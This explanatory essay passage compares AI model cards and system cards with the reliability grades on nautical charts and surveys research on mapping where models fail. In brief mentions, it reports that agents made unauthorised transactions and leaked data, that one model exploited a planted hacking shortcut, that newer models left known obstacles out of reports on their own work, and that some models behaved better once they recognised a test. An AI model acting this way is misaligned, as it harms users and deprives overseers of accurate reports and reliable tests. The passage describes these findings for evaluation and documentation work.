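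Another section covers out-of-scope uses, and the proposal's examples are specific. One is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of a word). A user can easily check whether this warning applies by counting the tokens before submitting a text. Another example limits a classifier to black-and-white images and directs people with colour images to a different model from the same group. The woodpecker experiment suggests that a warning needs to offer an alternative like this. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) keeps the idea in its template, which calls for suitable alternative models where possible.

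However, a reader cannot tell from "out of scope" why a use is excluded. The developer may have tried short texts and had poor results, or may never have tried them. Grade D on a chart is ambiguous in the same way. The format also lets developers define uses as broadly or narrowly as they like, and no rule like the one for confidence zones requires them to account for the inputs a card leaves out.

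### What developers fill in

In *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Developers were especially likely to leave the sections on limitations and evaluation blank. Of the evaluation sections they filled in, only 26.9% contained results such as accuracy scores, and 37.8% described the test data. The researchers sorted the text by topic, so they may have missed some results.

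About 89% of the completed limitations sections in the top 100 cards included disclaimers. A general disclaimer that the output may be wrong or biased applies to every input, so it can't help anyone decide which outputs to check.

Those cards are now several years old, and Hugging Face hosts models by students and hobbyists as well as companies. More recent evidence is still discouraging. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025) describes industry documentation as focused on performance, with little on risk and accountability, and hard to compare between projects. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a position paper, adds that the scores themselves may mislead, citing research that found a significant gap between the performance developers claimed and what their models achieved when other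 people used them.

An audit that looks only at model cards can make developers seem more secretive than they are. *ES-Trace* (2026) examined what the developers of 26 code-writing models disclose about matters such as labour and environmental impact. Their technical papers contained more about the environment than their cards did. None of the 26 cards included a data field for carbon emissions, though they could have. Similarly, electronic charts had a field for survey dates, but offices rarely filled it in. Adding a template field for untested inputs would therefore achieve little unless someone checked that developers filled it in.

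The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by university researchers, also scores large developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score fell from 58 in the previous edition to about 40 in 2025, though the drop may partly reflect a stricter test, because the researchers had revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, so a large company can meet nearly all of them. But many of the indicators concern training data, computing power and how people use the models, and a company could score well without saying which kinds of input its model handles badly.

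### Recent cards beside chart zones

The large laboratories publish much more than the average developer on Hugging Face. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared on 17 November, about a week after Anthropic announced its newest models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a web page listing the company's shorter documents, includes one from 5 November.

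The table compares documents of this kind with five features of chart zones. Charts have some of these features, especially the dates, more in principle than in practice.

| Feature of chart zones | Closest equivalent in AI documents | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Every area has a grade | OpenAI's separate rates for seven kinds of unwanted action | Rates for each kind of input |
| Unassessed areas have their own grade | OpenAI's note about a behaviour its tests did not measure | A standard mark that readers can look for |
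| Evidence has a date | OpenAI's change log and Google's dated list of cards | Dates for the tests themselves |
| Offices share published criteria | OpenAI's formula for adjusting medical scores | Criteria that all developers use and keep from card to card |
| Software can read the grade | Data fields in Hugging Face cards | Agreed names for input regions, and completed fields |

#### Grades for every region

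The long system cards mostly deal with danger. The GPT-6.2 card has chapters on biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's card, covers a similar range, including influence campaigns and attacks on AI agents. This information helps outsiders judge whether a company should have released a model, but someone who wants to know whether the model can review contracts needs different tests.

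OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, includes some results that an ordinary business could use. OpenAI tested the model in applications such as email, web browsing and sales software, and gave it deliberately ambiguous instructions. In some runs the model also had a confirmation policy, which set out when it should stop and ask for the user's approval.

| Unwanted outcome | Without the policy | With the policy |
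|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leaks | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages to outsiders | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Disruption of a service | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Destructive actions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Weakened security | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Getting round restrictions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Any of these | 3.4% | 3.0% |

A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, could act on these figures. The approval step seems to prevent some unauthorised purchases, so it is worth keeping. It has no visible effect on data leaks, so a firm worried about leaks should limit which files the model can open.

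But the table lists results by kind of failure, and a reliability map needs to list them by kind of input. A navigator can see a grade D zone on the chart and steer around it, but a manager who knows that 4.5% of the test tasks ended in a data leak can't tell which of tomorrow's tasks are likely to. The table also omits the number of trials behind each rate, so a reader can't judge how reassuring a zero is. OpenAI does give margins of error for its results on jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules).

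The same card shows how much a score depends on the choice of test, even within one field. On four versions of HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded against a list of criteria, GPT-6 Astra scored between 36.6 and 95.5 out of 100. The published table does not break these scores down by medical specialty or type of patient, so a children's clinic would still have to run its own trial.

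In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous generation explained that the company releases the same model in two forms. Fable, which anyone can use, has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. A test of Mythos, the less restricted form, may therefore be little help in predicting how Fable will respond to a question about viruses. A reliability map would have to state which form the testers used, and with which safeguards.

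The same card describes the September model as an advance in "coding, knowledge work, and problem-solving". That may well be true, but "knowledge work" is too broad to be a useful input region. Epoch's October tests fell within it, and Fable 5.1 did well on some and badly on others. Anthropic's launch page for the November models lists individual successes, including a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. These show that such results are possible, but a customer also needs to know how often the models fail.

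Google's cards are shorter and sometimes refer readers to other documents. On 30 July, Google DeepMind (2026) published a card for Gemini Robotics ER 2, a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Readers must look up its known limitations in the card for a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash. Google's list dates the latest update of that card to 19 May, ten weeks earlier, so it can't include anything the company has learned since then from testing the robotics model. The test results are in charts in a separate announcement. A warehouse operator who wants to know how well the model judges distances in poor light would have to search three documents.

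#### An "unassessed" grade

OpenAI comes closest to marking an area as unassessed when it discusses AI agents that communicate with one another. In internal testing, it noticed that agents working for the same user in Codex, its coding tool, sometimes exchanged messages. It states that none of the measurements in that part of the card capture this tendency. A company that runs several agents at once therefore knows that the published results don't cover its situation, and it can begin with a small trial and read the messages.

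OpenAI also cautions against reading too much into a perfect result. In one test, it hid a tempting shortcut in the computer systems around some very hard hacking exercises. GPT-6 Astra never attacked it, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI says the test involved only two planted services and "provides limited evidence about other tasks". Six days after publication, it added a note warning that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

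These statements appear wherever the subject comes up in a very long document. On a chart, the letter U means the same thing everywhere and software can search for it. An AI customer has to read the whole card to find out what the developer did not test, and if the card doesn't mention a subject, it is hard to tell why. OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, because recent models had nearly perfect scores on them. Without this explanation, a reader would not know that the results were missing because the models had done so well.

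#### Dates

*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) criticizes developers for rarely updating their documentation when they change a model. The GPT-6 Astra card is an exception, with six change log entries from the first four weeks. One, dated 22 September, corrects the HealthBench scores because OpenAI had set up the original evaluation incorrectly. Anyone who had already copied the old scores into a purchasing report could see from the log that they needed replacing.

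Most of the tests have no dates, which matters because a model can change while keeping its name. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models and differ from the figures it published at launch. Google's list gives a "published or updated" date for nearly every card, but that date applies to the document, not the tests. Similarly, a new edition of a chart can contain soundings from the 1970s.

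New models also arrive quickly: about ten weeks separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, and Fable 5.1 from Fable 5.2. Resetting every grade to "unassessed" at each release, as if after an earthquake, is probably too strict, since a new version often resembles the old one. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI found that the new models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. But they were more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on their own work. A customer who relied on the September results would have missed that change. A firm that knew about it could compare the model's final report with the log of its actions.

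#### Criteria

On HealthBench, longer answers tend to earn more points, so OpenAI adjusts the scores for length and publishes the formula, which lets any reader check the result. On the version for clinicians, a model loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so it lost 1.47 × 1,185 ÷ 500, or about 3.5 points, which lowered its raw score of 68.2 to the published 64.7.

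Comparisons between developers, or even between two cards from one developer, are less reliable. OpenAI advises against comparing most scores with those in its earlier cards, because its policies, graders and test questions keep changing. Results for the same weakness can also differ widely within a single card. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.79% for resistance to hidden instructions in OpenAI's own tests. Gray Swan, an outside testing company, estimated that attackers given 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time. Both figures may be right, because the attacks differed and Gray Swan counted repeated attempts. Gray Swan's figure matters more to a firm whose agent reads email from strangers all day.

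Tests for dangerous behaviour also have a problem that seabed surveys don't, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

#### A form that software can read

A program that sends contracts to an AI model has no equivalent of a chart's machine-readable grades. System cards are written for people, and many of their results appear only as images of graphs. Software could extract the numbers from the tables, but the cards have no codes for categories such as "German contract, more than 100 pages" that the program could match to the document it is sending.

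The August position paper mentions one alternative, called learnware. Learnware's designers derive a specification from each model's behaviour and attach it to the model, so that software can match models to tasks. This avoids relying on the developer's description, though a person choosing a model would probably still want a description in words.

### What a deployer can do with a stated limitation

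Some limitation statements are too vague to act on. Google Cloud warns that its Gemini products may do badly on edge cases, which it defines as unusual situations that "aren't well represented in the training data". Customers can't see the training data, so they can't tell whether a 1950s lease or a contract in Swiss German counts as an edge case. The warning would be useful if Google added a list of examples.

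OpenAI's statements about its error rates are more helpful, though mostly as warnings against wrong conclusions. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that earlier models handled badly, and notes that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Customers can use such results to choose between two models, but not to estimate how many errors to expect in a month. They would need to check a random sample of their own work to estimate that.

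The same caution applies to OpenAI's test of factual errors, which uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing mistakes. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these conversations than GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the flagged mistakes came from earlier models, the test is good at showing whether old weak areas have improved, but it is poor at finding new ones and misses any error that users did not notice.

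OpenAI also replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff to see how the new model would have behaved. These tasks are closer to a sample of ordinary work. Serious warnings fell by about 53%, but OpenAI describes this mainly as evidence about its internal use, because its customers' tasks differ from its employees'.

### What the rules require

Companies made voluntary promises before most of the law was in place. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. Fortune (2025) reported in April that Gemini 2.5 Pro was available without a model card, a week after a spokesperson had called the card "forthcoming". Google published one later. The commitment had no deadline, so customers didn't have the card while they were deciding whether to adopt the model.

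Article 13 of the EU's AI Act is the legal rule that comes closest to requiring a reliability map. It applies to high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. The provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and "any known and foreseeable circumstances that may have an impact" on it. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover the system's performance for particular groups of people. Deployers must by law follow the instructions, so a limit stated there has more force than one in an ordinary model card.

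Article 13 does not explicitly require a list of untested inputs. A cautious provider might treat a lack of testing on an obvious kind of input as a foreseeable problem, but another could say nothing and argue that it knew of no weakness. Many everyday uses, including most reviews of commercial contracts, also fall outside the high-risk category.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on December 2027 for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules. Few deployers can therefore expect Article 13 instructions yet.

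Separate rules in the Act have applied to general-purpose models such as GPT-6.2 and Claude since August 2025. Developers must give companies that build products on these models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. The EU's voluntary code of practice includes a documentation form for this purpose. Its fields include intended uses, types of input and output, training data and energy consumption, but there is no field for test results by kind of input. Developers don't have to make the completed form public. Under a different chapter of the code, developers of the most powerful models report to the EU's AI Office on their tests for severe risks.

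This gap could affect enforcement. According to *PASTA* (2026), which presents software for checking AI systems against several sets of rules, most regulatory audits use documentation as their main evidence. If a form has no question about which inputs the developer tested, an auditor who relies on it is unlikely to find out.

California's law on the most advanced AI models, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a short report with each new model. The report must include the model's intended uses, any general restrictions on its use and the languages it supports. The list of languages at least identifies regions of input, but "supported" can mean anything from fluent to barely usable. A customer with German contracts would learn only that the developer expects the model to work in German.

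American health software has had the most detailed requirements. From January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 required developers of certified medical-records software to let users see 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supplied. These include known limitations and "cautioned out-of-scope" uses, meaning the tasks, settings or patients for which the developer advises against using the tool. They also include how well the tool performed on data from outside the developer's own source. If nobody has such results, the software must show the doctor that the information is not available, much like the U on a chart.

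In December 2025, the office responsible for the rule proposed to repeal these requirements as part of a wider cut in regulation. A hospital that relies on them should check the rule's current status and, if necessary, write the same requirements into its supplier contracts.

The Coalition for Health AI, a group of hospitals and technology companies, offers a voluntary model card that could serve as a starting point. It too has a field for cautioned out-of-scope settings and uses. A buyer could ask the supplier to use that field to separate settings where the tool did badly from settings where nobody has tried it. The distinction matters to a rural clinic considering a tool that its developer has tested only in large city hospitals.

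### Why developers disclose less

Testing many regions takes a lot of time. Suppose a developer divides contracts by five languages, three lengths and ten types, which makes 150 regions. With 40 test contracts in each, a lawyer would have to judge 6,000 outputs. At 15 minutes each, this would take 1,500 hours, or most of a working year, and the next model might arrive ten weeks later. Software that drafts model cards saves some of the writing, but someone still has to run the tests and judge the answers.

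A developer may reasonably decide that testing every region costs too much, but it should still say which regions it tested, because it already has that information. Google Cloud notes that language models are so versatile that it is hard to predict every kind of unintended output. Developers can still record what they have tested, just as surveyors record where they have searched even though they can't predict every rock.

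Trade secrecy is a stronger argument for withholding details of the training data or a model's design, from which a competitor could learn a lot, than for withholding a list of weak regions, which a competitor could discover by using the product. The commercial risk of publishing that list is probably embarrassment. A company that publishes a 30% failure rate on long contracts may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing, even if the rival's product is worse. A national hydrographic office that gives its own waters a D has much less to fear from competitors. The risk to companies is an argument for requiring every developer to disclose, which would remove the disadvantage of being first.

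The most serious security objection is misuse, since a list of the exact prompts that defeat a model's safeguards would help attackers. OpenAI publishes success rates for broad types of attack, which show customers the risk without revealing the method.

Even an ordinary weak region could be abused. If people knew that a system tended to miss clauses near the end of long contracts, someone could hide an unfavourable clause there. But a dishonest counterparty with access to the same product could find that weakness by experimenting, while the customer who most needs the warning may not know to look for it.

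## What measurement studies show about mapping a model's errors

Unlike a place at sea, a prompt (the text or image a user gives an AI system) has no latitude or longitude to show which input region it belongs to. Two prompts that look alike can also differ greatly in difficulty.

Researchers have built several substitutes for a chart's geographic coordinates. Ecologists and chemists measure how far a new case lies from a model's training data. Researchers who study language models rate questions by the abilities they require, or use software to group them. A map based on any of these is useful only if it predicts errors on inputs that its makers did not use to draw it.

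### Distance from the training data

Ecologists often train a model on measurements from field sites and then use it to map a continent or the whole world. Some of these maps extend far beyond the data. One global map of nematodes (tiny soil worms) includes central Africa and north-east Asia, where the model had no training samples. In *Predicting into unknown space?*, Meyer and Pebesma (2020) propose a way to mark such places. They define a model's "area of applicability" as the area where its average error should match its error in testing.

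Their coordinates are the variables that the model takes as input, such as summer temperature and winter rainfall. For each point on the map, the software does the following:

1. It puts the variables on a common scale by subtracting each one's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. It multiplies each variable by its importance to the model, so that a difference in an irrelevant variable hardly counts.
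3. It measures the straight-line distance, in these units, from the new point to the nearest training point.
4. It divides that distance by the average distance between all pairs of training points. The result is the dissimilarity index.

In the paper's example, the new place is 2.46 units from the nearest training point, and training points are 2.29 units apart on average. The index is therefore 2.46 ÷ 2.29, or 1.07, which means the new place differs from its closest match in the training data slightly more than two typical training points differ from each other.

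The threshold comes from cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error. The researcher splits the training data into parts, often ten, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each part has been tested. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the index for each training point in the same way as before, but measure its distance only to points in the other parts. This shows how unfamiliar the test cases were when the researcher measured the error. Meyer and Pebesma set the threshold at the value that 95% of the training points do not exceed. Places above it are outside the area of applicability, and the map shows them in a separate colour instead of giving a prediction.

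To choose the 95% threshold, the researchers needed to know a variable's true value at every location, so they generated 81 versions of an imaginary variable from real climate data for Europe. They then sampled each version at 25 to 100 random sites, for 972 simulations in all. With the 95% threshold, the true error inside the area differed from the cross-validation error by an average of only 0.002. Outside the area, the true error was much larger.

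One simulation, with 50 sample sites, shows what the map adds. The imaginary variable ran from 0 to 1.

| Where the error was measured | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Cross-validation on the 50 sites | 0.08 |
| Whole map | 0.10 |
| Inside the area of applicability | 0.07 |
| Outside it | 0.38 |

An error of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1 makes a prediction nearly worthless, but it barely affects the average for the whole map because, judging from the figures, only about 4% of the map lay outside the area. The Alps and the west coast of Norway stood out as unlike the sampled sites.

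In this simulation, the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the true error, and a more common measure of uncertainty did worse. The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees (500 here), and researchers often treat large differences among those predictions as a warning. The differences did not match the true errors, because trees trained on the same data can all make similar wrong predictions about an unfamiliar place.

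The boundary also depends on which error the researcher reports. When Meyer and Pebesma took ten samples around each of 50 locations and split them at random, nearly every test point had a close neighbour in the training data, and the cross-validation error was 0.021. When they held out whole clusters instead, it rose to 0.039. Each error was roughly right within its own area, but the area for the lower error was much smaller. Similarly, if an AI developer tests a system on 40 contracts from one client, the result may be accurate for that client's contracts but too optimistic for everyone else's.

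These simulations make the method look somewhat better than it is. The imaginary variable depended directly on the climate data, so unfamiliar conditions caused most of the errors. With real measurements, a model also makes mistakes in familiar conditions because its input variables leave out something important. It may also happen to be right in an unfamiliar place. A place outside the area is therefore closer to a U on a chart than to a D, because nobody has good grounds for expecting the model to work there.

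The method is now available in CAST, a free software package. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes an addition that counts how many training points lie close enough to support a prediction. A place with one similar training point can have the same dissimilarity index as a place with fifty, but the prediction for the place with fifty has much better support.

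Nobody outside the laboratories could apply this directly to a large language model, because developers rarely publish the training data. A customer could instead measure how far a new contract is from the contracts already used to check the system. This would show which work falls in untested regions, if the customer had a good way to measure the distance between two contracts.

### A required boundary for chemical models

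Chemical regulators made such boundaries part of a model's documentation two decades ago. They accept some predictions from (Q)SAR models, which estimate a substance's toxicity or other properties from its molecular structure. In November 2004, OECD member countries agreed on five items that should accompany a model used for regulation. The third item in OECD's *Principles for the Validation, for Regulatory Purposes, of (Quantitative) Structure-Activity Relationship Models* (2004) is "a defined domain of applicability". The others are a clear statement of what the model predicts, an unambiguous algorithm, measures of its performance, and an explanation of the mechanism where possible.

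The principle did not specify how to draw the boundary, and modellers came up with many methods. Hanser, Barber and colleagues (2016), in *Applicability domain*, complain that this variety confuses users and makes it almost impossible to compare the domains of different models. Hydrographic offices that grade old surveys by different national rules have created much the same problem. Hanser and colleagues propose separating confidence in the model, confidence in the individual prediction and confidence in the decision based on it.

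Regulators have since taken a similar approach. A sound model can still give a bad prediction for a particular substance, so OECD (2023) added principles and checklists for judging individual predictions. An assessor checks that the input was correct, that the substance falls within the model's domain, that the prediction is reliable and that the result suits its purpose. The European Chemicals Agency says that if a company submits two predictions and one is unreliable and outside its model's domain, the agency may consider only the other.

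Under the OECD procedure, a boundary affects a decision, whereas a navigator can sail through a D zone without anyone objecting. Contract-review software could follow the same rule by sending any contract outside its tested regions to a lawyer. The OECD documents describe this procedure but do not measure how many wrong predictions it catches.

### Rating questions by what they demand

Unlike toxicity models, which always take a molecule as input, language models get questions about almost anything. In *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) rate the demands of answering each question. They call their collection of rated questions ADeLe, for "annotated demand levels".

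ADeLe rates questions on 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess. For example, in one psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and does not see Anne move it to a box. The question of where Sally will look for the marble may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

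A level of 4 is supposed to mean the same on every scale. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people could answer correctly at each level as at the level below. On the knowledge scales, the levels run roughly from elementary school to graduate study. The researchers did not calibrate the levels against people's actual results. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to do this with questions that people have already answered, using a language model to estimate how the whole world's population would have done on them.

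GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, three to each item, and discussed any large disagreements. GPT-4o's agreement with them averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, averaged 0.83, so a law firm could probably use it to rate confidential contracts on its own computers.

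#### From ratings to a profile

The researchers then run a language model on the rated questions and build a profile of its abilities, one scale at a time. For knowledge of natural science, for example, they take each level in turn and keep only the questions on which no other demand is higher, so that a failure is probably due to a lack of scientific knowledge. They calculate the share of correct answers at each level, fit an S-shaped curve, and use it to find the model's "ability", which is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

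The preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) gives an example. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had a natural science ability of 4.3, based on the 3,785 questions that qualified for the curve. Its average score on those questions was 62%. If a tester repeated the 699 hardest questions 500 times each, the average would drop below 40%, but the ability would still be 4.3. The profile therefore avoids a weakness of single scores, which change with the mix of questions.

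A model with an ability of 4.3 still gets half the questions at that level wrong, so 4.3 is not a safe working limit. Someone who needs 99% accuracy has to look at the rest of the curve. If two models both have an ability of 4.3, the one with a steep curve might answer 99% of level 2 questions correctly, and the one with a gentler curve only 86%. Among the real models, the curves were steep for attention and gentle for social science, so a question's level predicts success better on the attention scale.

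Profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a fairly small reasoning model, had abilities of 4.2 to 4.5 on three reasoning scales. Its scores on four benchmarks that supposedly test reasoning were very different:

| Benchmark | Score | Demands of the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | Low on all three reasoning scales |
| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | Lower than OlymMATH Hard for reasoning, similar otherwise |
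| GPQA | 59.1% | Easier reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but a lot of scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | Around level 4 for reasoning, and sometimes 5 |

A customer would learn very little from a model card that gave only a score for "reasoning". The same study found that none of the 20 benchmarks in ADeLe both measured only what its makers claimed and covered a good range of difficulty. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but its questions mostly test how well a model finds the relevant details in a patient's notes. A hospital could draw the wrong conclusion from the benchmark's name, so a reliability map should describe the test questions as well as name the test.

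### Finding weak regions automatically

The ADeLe researchers chose their scales in advance. Another approach is to search a model's test results for groups of questions on which it does badly. In *EvalTree*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built software that finds these groups and describes each one in words.

A language model first writes a short description of the ability each question tests, without mentioning its subject matter. The software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. It uses these lists to divide the questions into groups, then keeps dividing each group until every question stands alone. The result is a tree with broad abilities near the top and narrow ones further down. A language model names each group by summarising the groups below it.

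The software then works down from the top and looks for groups where the model's accuracy is significantly below a threshold that the user sets. It reports a group only if all its reasonably large subgroups are also below the threshold. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic arithmetic operations, "algebra" is too broad a label, so the software continues down to something like "abstract algebra". On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of questions on counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

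Testing many groups produces some false alarms. If a model's true accuracy were exactly at the threshold in 200 groups, a test with a 5% error rate would flag about ten of them by chance. The rule about subgroups should remove some of these, but Zeng and colleagues do not formally correct for the number of tests. A developer should therefore check each weak region on new questions before publishing a list of them.

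Two older methods, TextDiff and QualEval, also look for a model's weaknesses. TextDiff shows a language model some of the questions that the tested model got right and some that it got wrong, and asks how they differ. QualEval sorts the questions into a fixed number of abilities, such as 20, all at one level of detail. To compare these methods with EvalTree, Zeng and colleagues generated artificial test results with ten weaknesses planted in them. EvalTree usually recovered the planted weaknesses more accurately than either older method. Finding 20 weaknesses on MATH cost about 20 times as much with TextDiff as with EvalTree, and about 8 times as much with QualEval.

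In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on extra problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree had found. Its accuracy on MATH rose 2.5 times as much as when they used general mathematics problems, which is good evidence that the weaknesses were real. The result also means that a developer who uses a map to improve a model makes the map out of date.

A low score sometimes reflects a flaw in the test rather than a weakness in the model. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, EvalTree found a group of questions about ethical and sensitive communication on which GPT-4 ranked below much weaker models. Many of these prompts were toxic requests, which GPT-4 had refused, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. A reliability map based on those votes would have recorded the refusals as a lack of skill.

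EvalTree's descriptions are easier for a person to use than ADeLe's 18 ratings. A teacher can recognise a trigonometry problem, but would not know offhand whether it rates a 3 or a 4 for logical reasoning. ADeLe's ratings are better suited to software, which could rate a contract before passing it to a model and withhold it if the model seemed likely to fail.

### Predicting errors on new material

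Zhou and colleagues tested whether their ratings predict success on questions not used to build the forecast. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest to turn a question's 19 numbers into a probability that the model would answer correctly. They compared its forecasts with those of two programs that worked from the question's text. One used word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words, and the other was a Llama model the researchers had trained for this task.

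The scores below show how well each program distinguishes a model's successes from its failures. Each score is the chance that the program gave a higher probability of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

| Questions used for the forecast | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama model |
|---|---|---|---|
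| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Questions from new tasks | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Questions from new benchmarks | 0.75 | Much larger fall | Much larger fall |

A firm's own contracts are most like a new benchmark, so 0.75 is the most relevant figure for a deployer. Forecasts this good would help a lawyer decide which contracts to check first, but given one contract the model handled correctly and one it got wrong, they would rank the two in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. The probabilities themselves were more accurate, differing from the actual success rates by an average of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks and 1 point on familiar tasks. The forecasts may therefore be better at predicting how many errors a large batch will contain than which answers will be wrong.

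The forecasts got worse mainly for the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. When the benchmark was new, forecast scores fell by 0.05 to 0.11 for these models and by 0.01 to 0.06 for the others. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because the 20 benchmarks leave many combinations of demands uncovered and contain few questions too hard for the best models. Charts have the same limitation, because interpolating between soundings is riskier where there are few of them.

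Both problems have probably grown since. All 15 models date from early 2025 or before, and current models would get many more of the questions right. The scales can be extended upwards, but only by writing harder questions. Nobody appears to have published a test of the forecasts on the leading models of 2026. ADeLe also leaves out images, tasks with long answers and questions with several acceptable answers, which excludes most office work, including nearly everything in Epoch AI's comparison.

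EvalTree was given an easier test, in which the new questions were of the same general kind as the old ones. Zeng and colleagues marked the weak groups on one part of a benchmark, then placed new questions in the tree by finding the closest group at each fork. Models generally scored below the threshold on new questions that landed in weak groups. This held for other questions from the same benchmark. It also held when the researchers built the tree from MATH and tested it on CollegeMath, or built it from one collection of chatbot conversations and tested it on two others. The results do not show whether weak groups in mathematics would help predict errors in contracts.

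The ratings can also help developers decide what to test. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of ADeLe's scales to pick a small set of questions that stands in for a large benchmark. A developer could use the same scales to look for combinations of demands that no test covers, as New Zealand hoped to use its chart grades to plan new surveys.

### Whether easy tasks are safe

The simplest map of a model's errors would have one boundary, separating easy tasks that the model does reliably from hard ones that it may get wrong. Users could apply it without software, since most people can tell roughly how hard a question is. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for such a boundary in 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023.

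The study used five kinds of task: adding numbers, solving anagrams, naming large cities near a given place, answering science questions, and reformatting or rearranging information. Each kind had 15 versions of the instructions. Volunteers estimated how often people would fail, and these estimates set the difficulty scale from 0 to 100.

Difficulty was a useful guide, as all the models made more mistakes on harder questions. But accuracy did not reach 100% even on the easiest questions. No LLaMA model got 60% of these right on any of the five tasks, once the researchers discounted lucky guesses on the science questions. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and it was almost perfect on easy questions only in science.

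In a second study, participants judged whether the models' answers were correct and often accepted wrong ones. They caught enough errors to make the combination of model and checker fairly safe only on easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are easy to verify. The newer models also declined questions less often than the older ones and gave more plausible wrong answers, so users had fewer signs that a question was too hard for the model.

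All of these models are now obsolete, and none used the long reasoning or tools of current systems. In an online follow-up, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues collected dozens of similar failures by models from later in 2024, including o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These examples are anecdotes, so they don't show how often such failures occurred.

#### The models of 2026

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google published in November, provides better evidence about current models. It has 544 easy prompts, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three close variants. People without tools usually took about a minute to solve an original, and they got 90.8% of the originals right.

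The researchers ran each prompt six times on 18 models. The top five averaged 96 to 98% on a single try, making fewer mistakes than the people did, although the people saw only the originals. A stricter measure was the chance that a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four for each of the four prompts in a family. The top five averaged 85.8% on this measure, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

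The models' errors cluster, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to map them. If a model with 97% accuracy were equally likely to fail on every prompt, it would get all 16 answers in a family right only about 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did this far more often, so their errors must be concentrated in a minority of families. Across all 18 models, 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, though only 58% of the prompts contained an image. More reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text.

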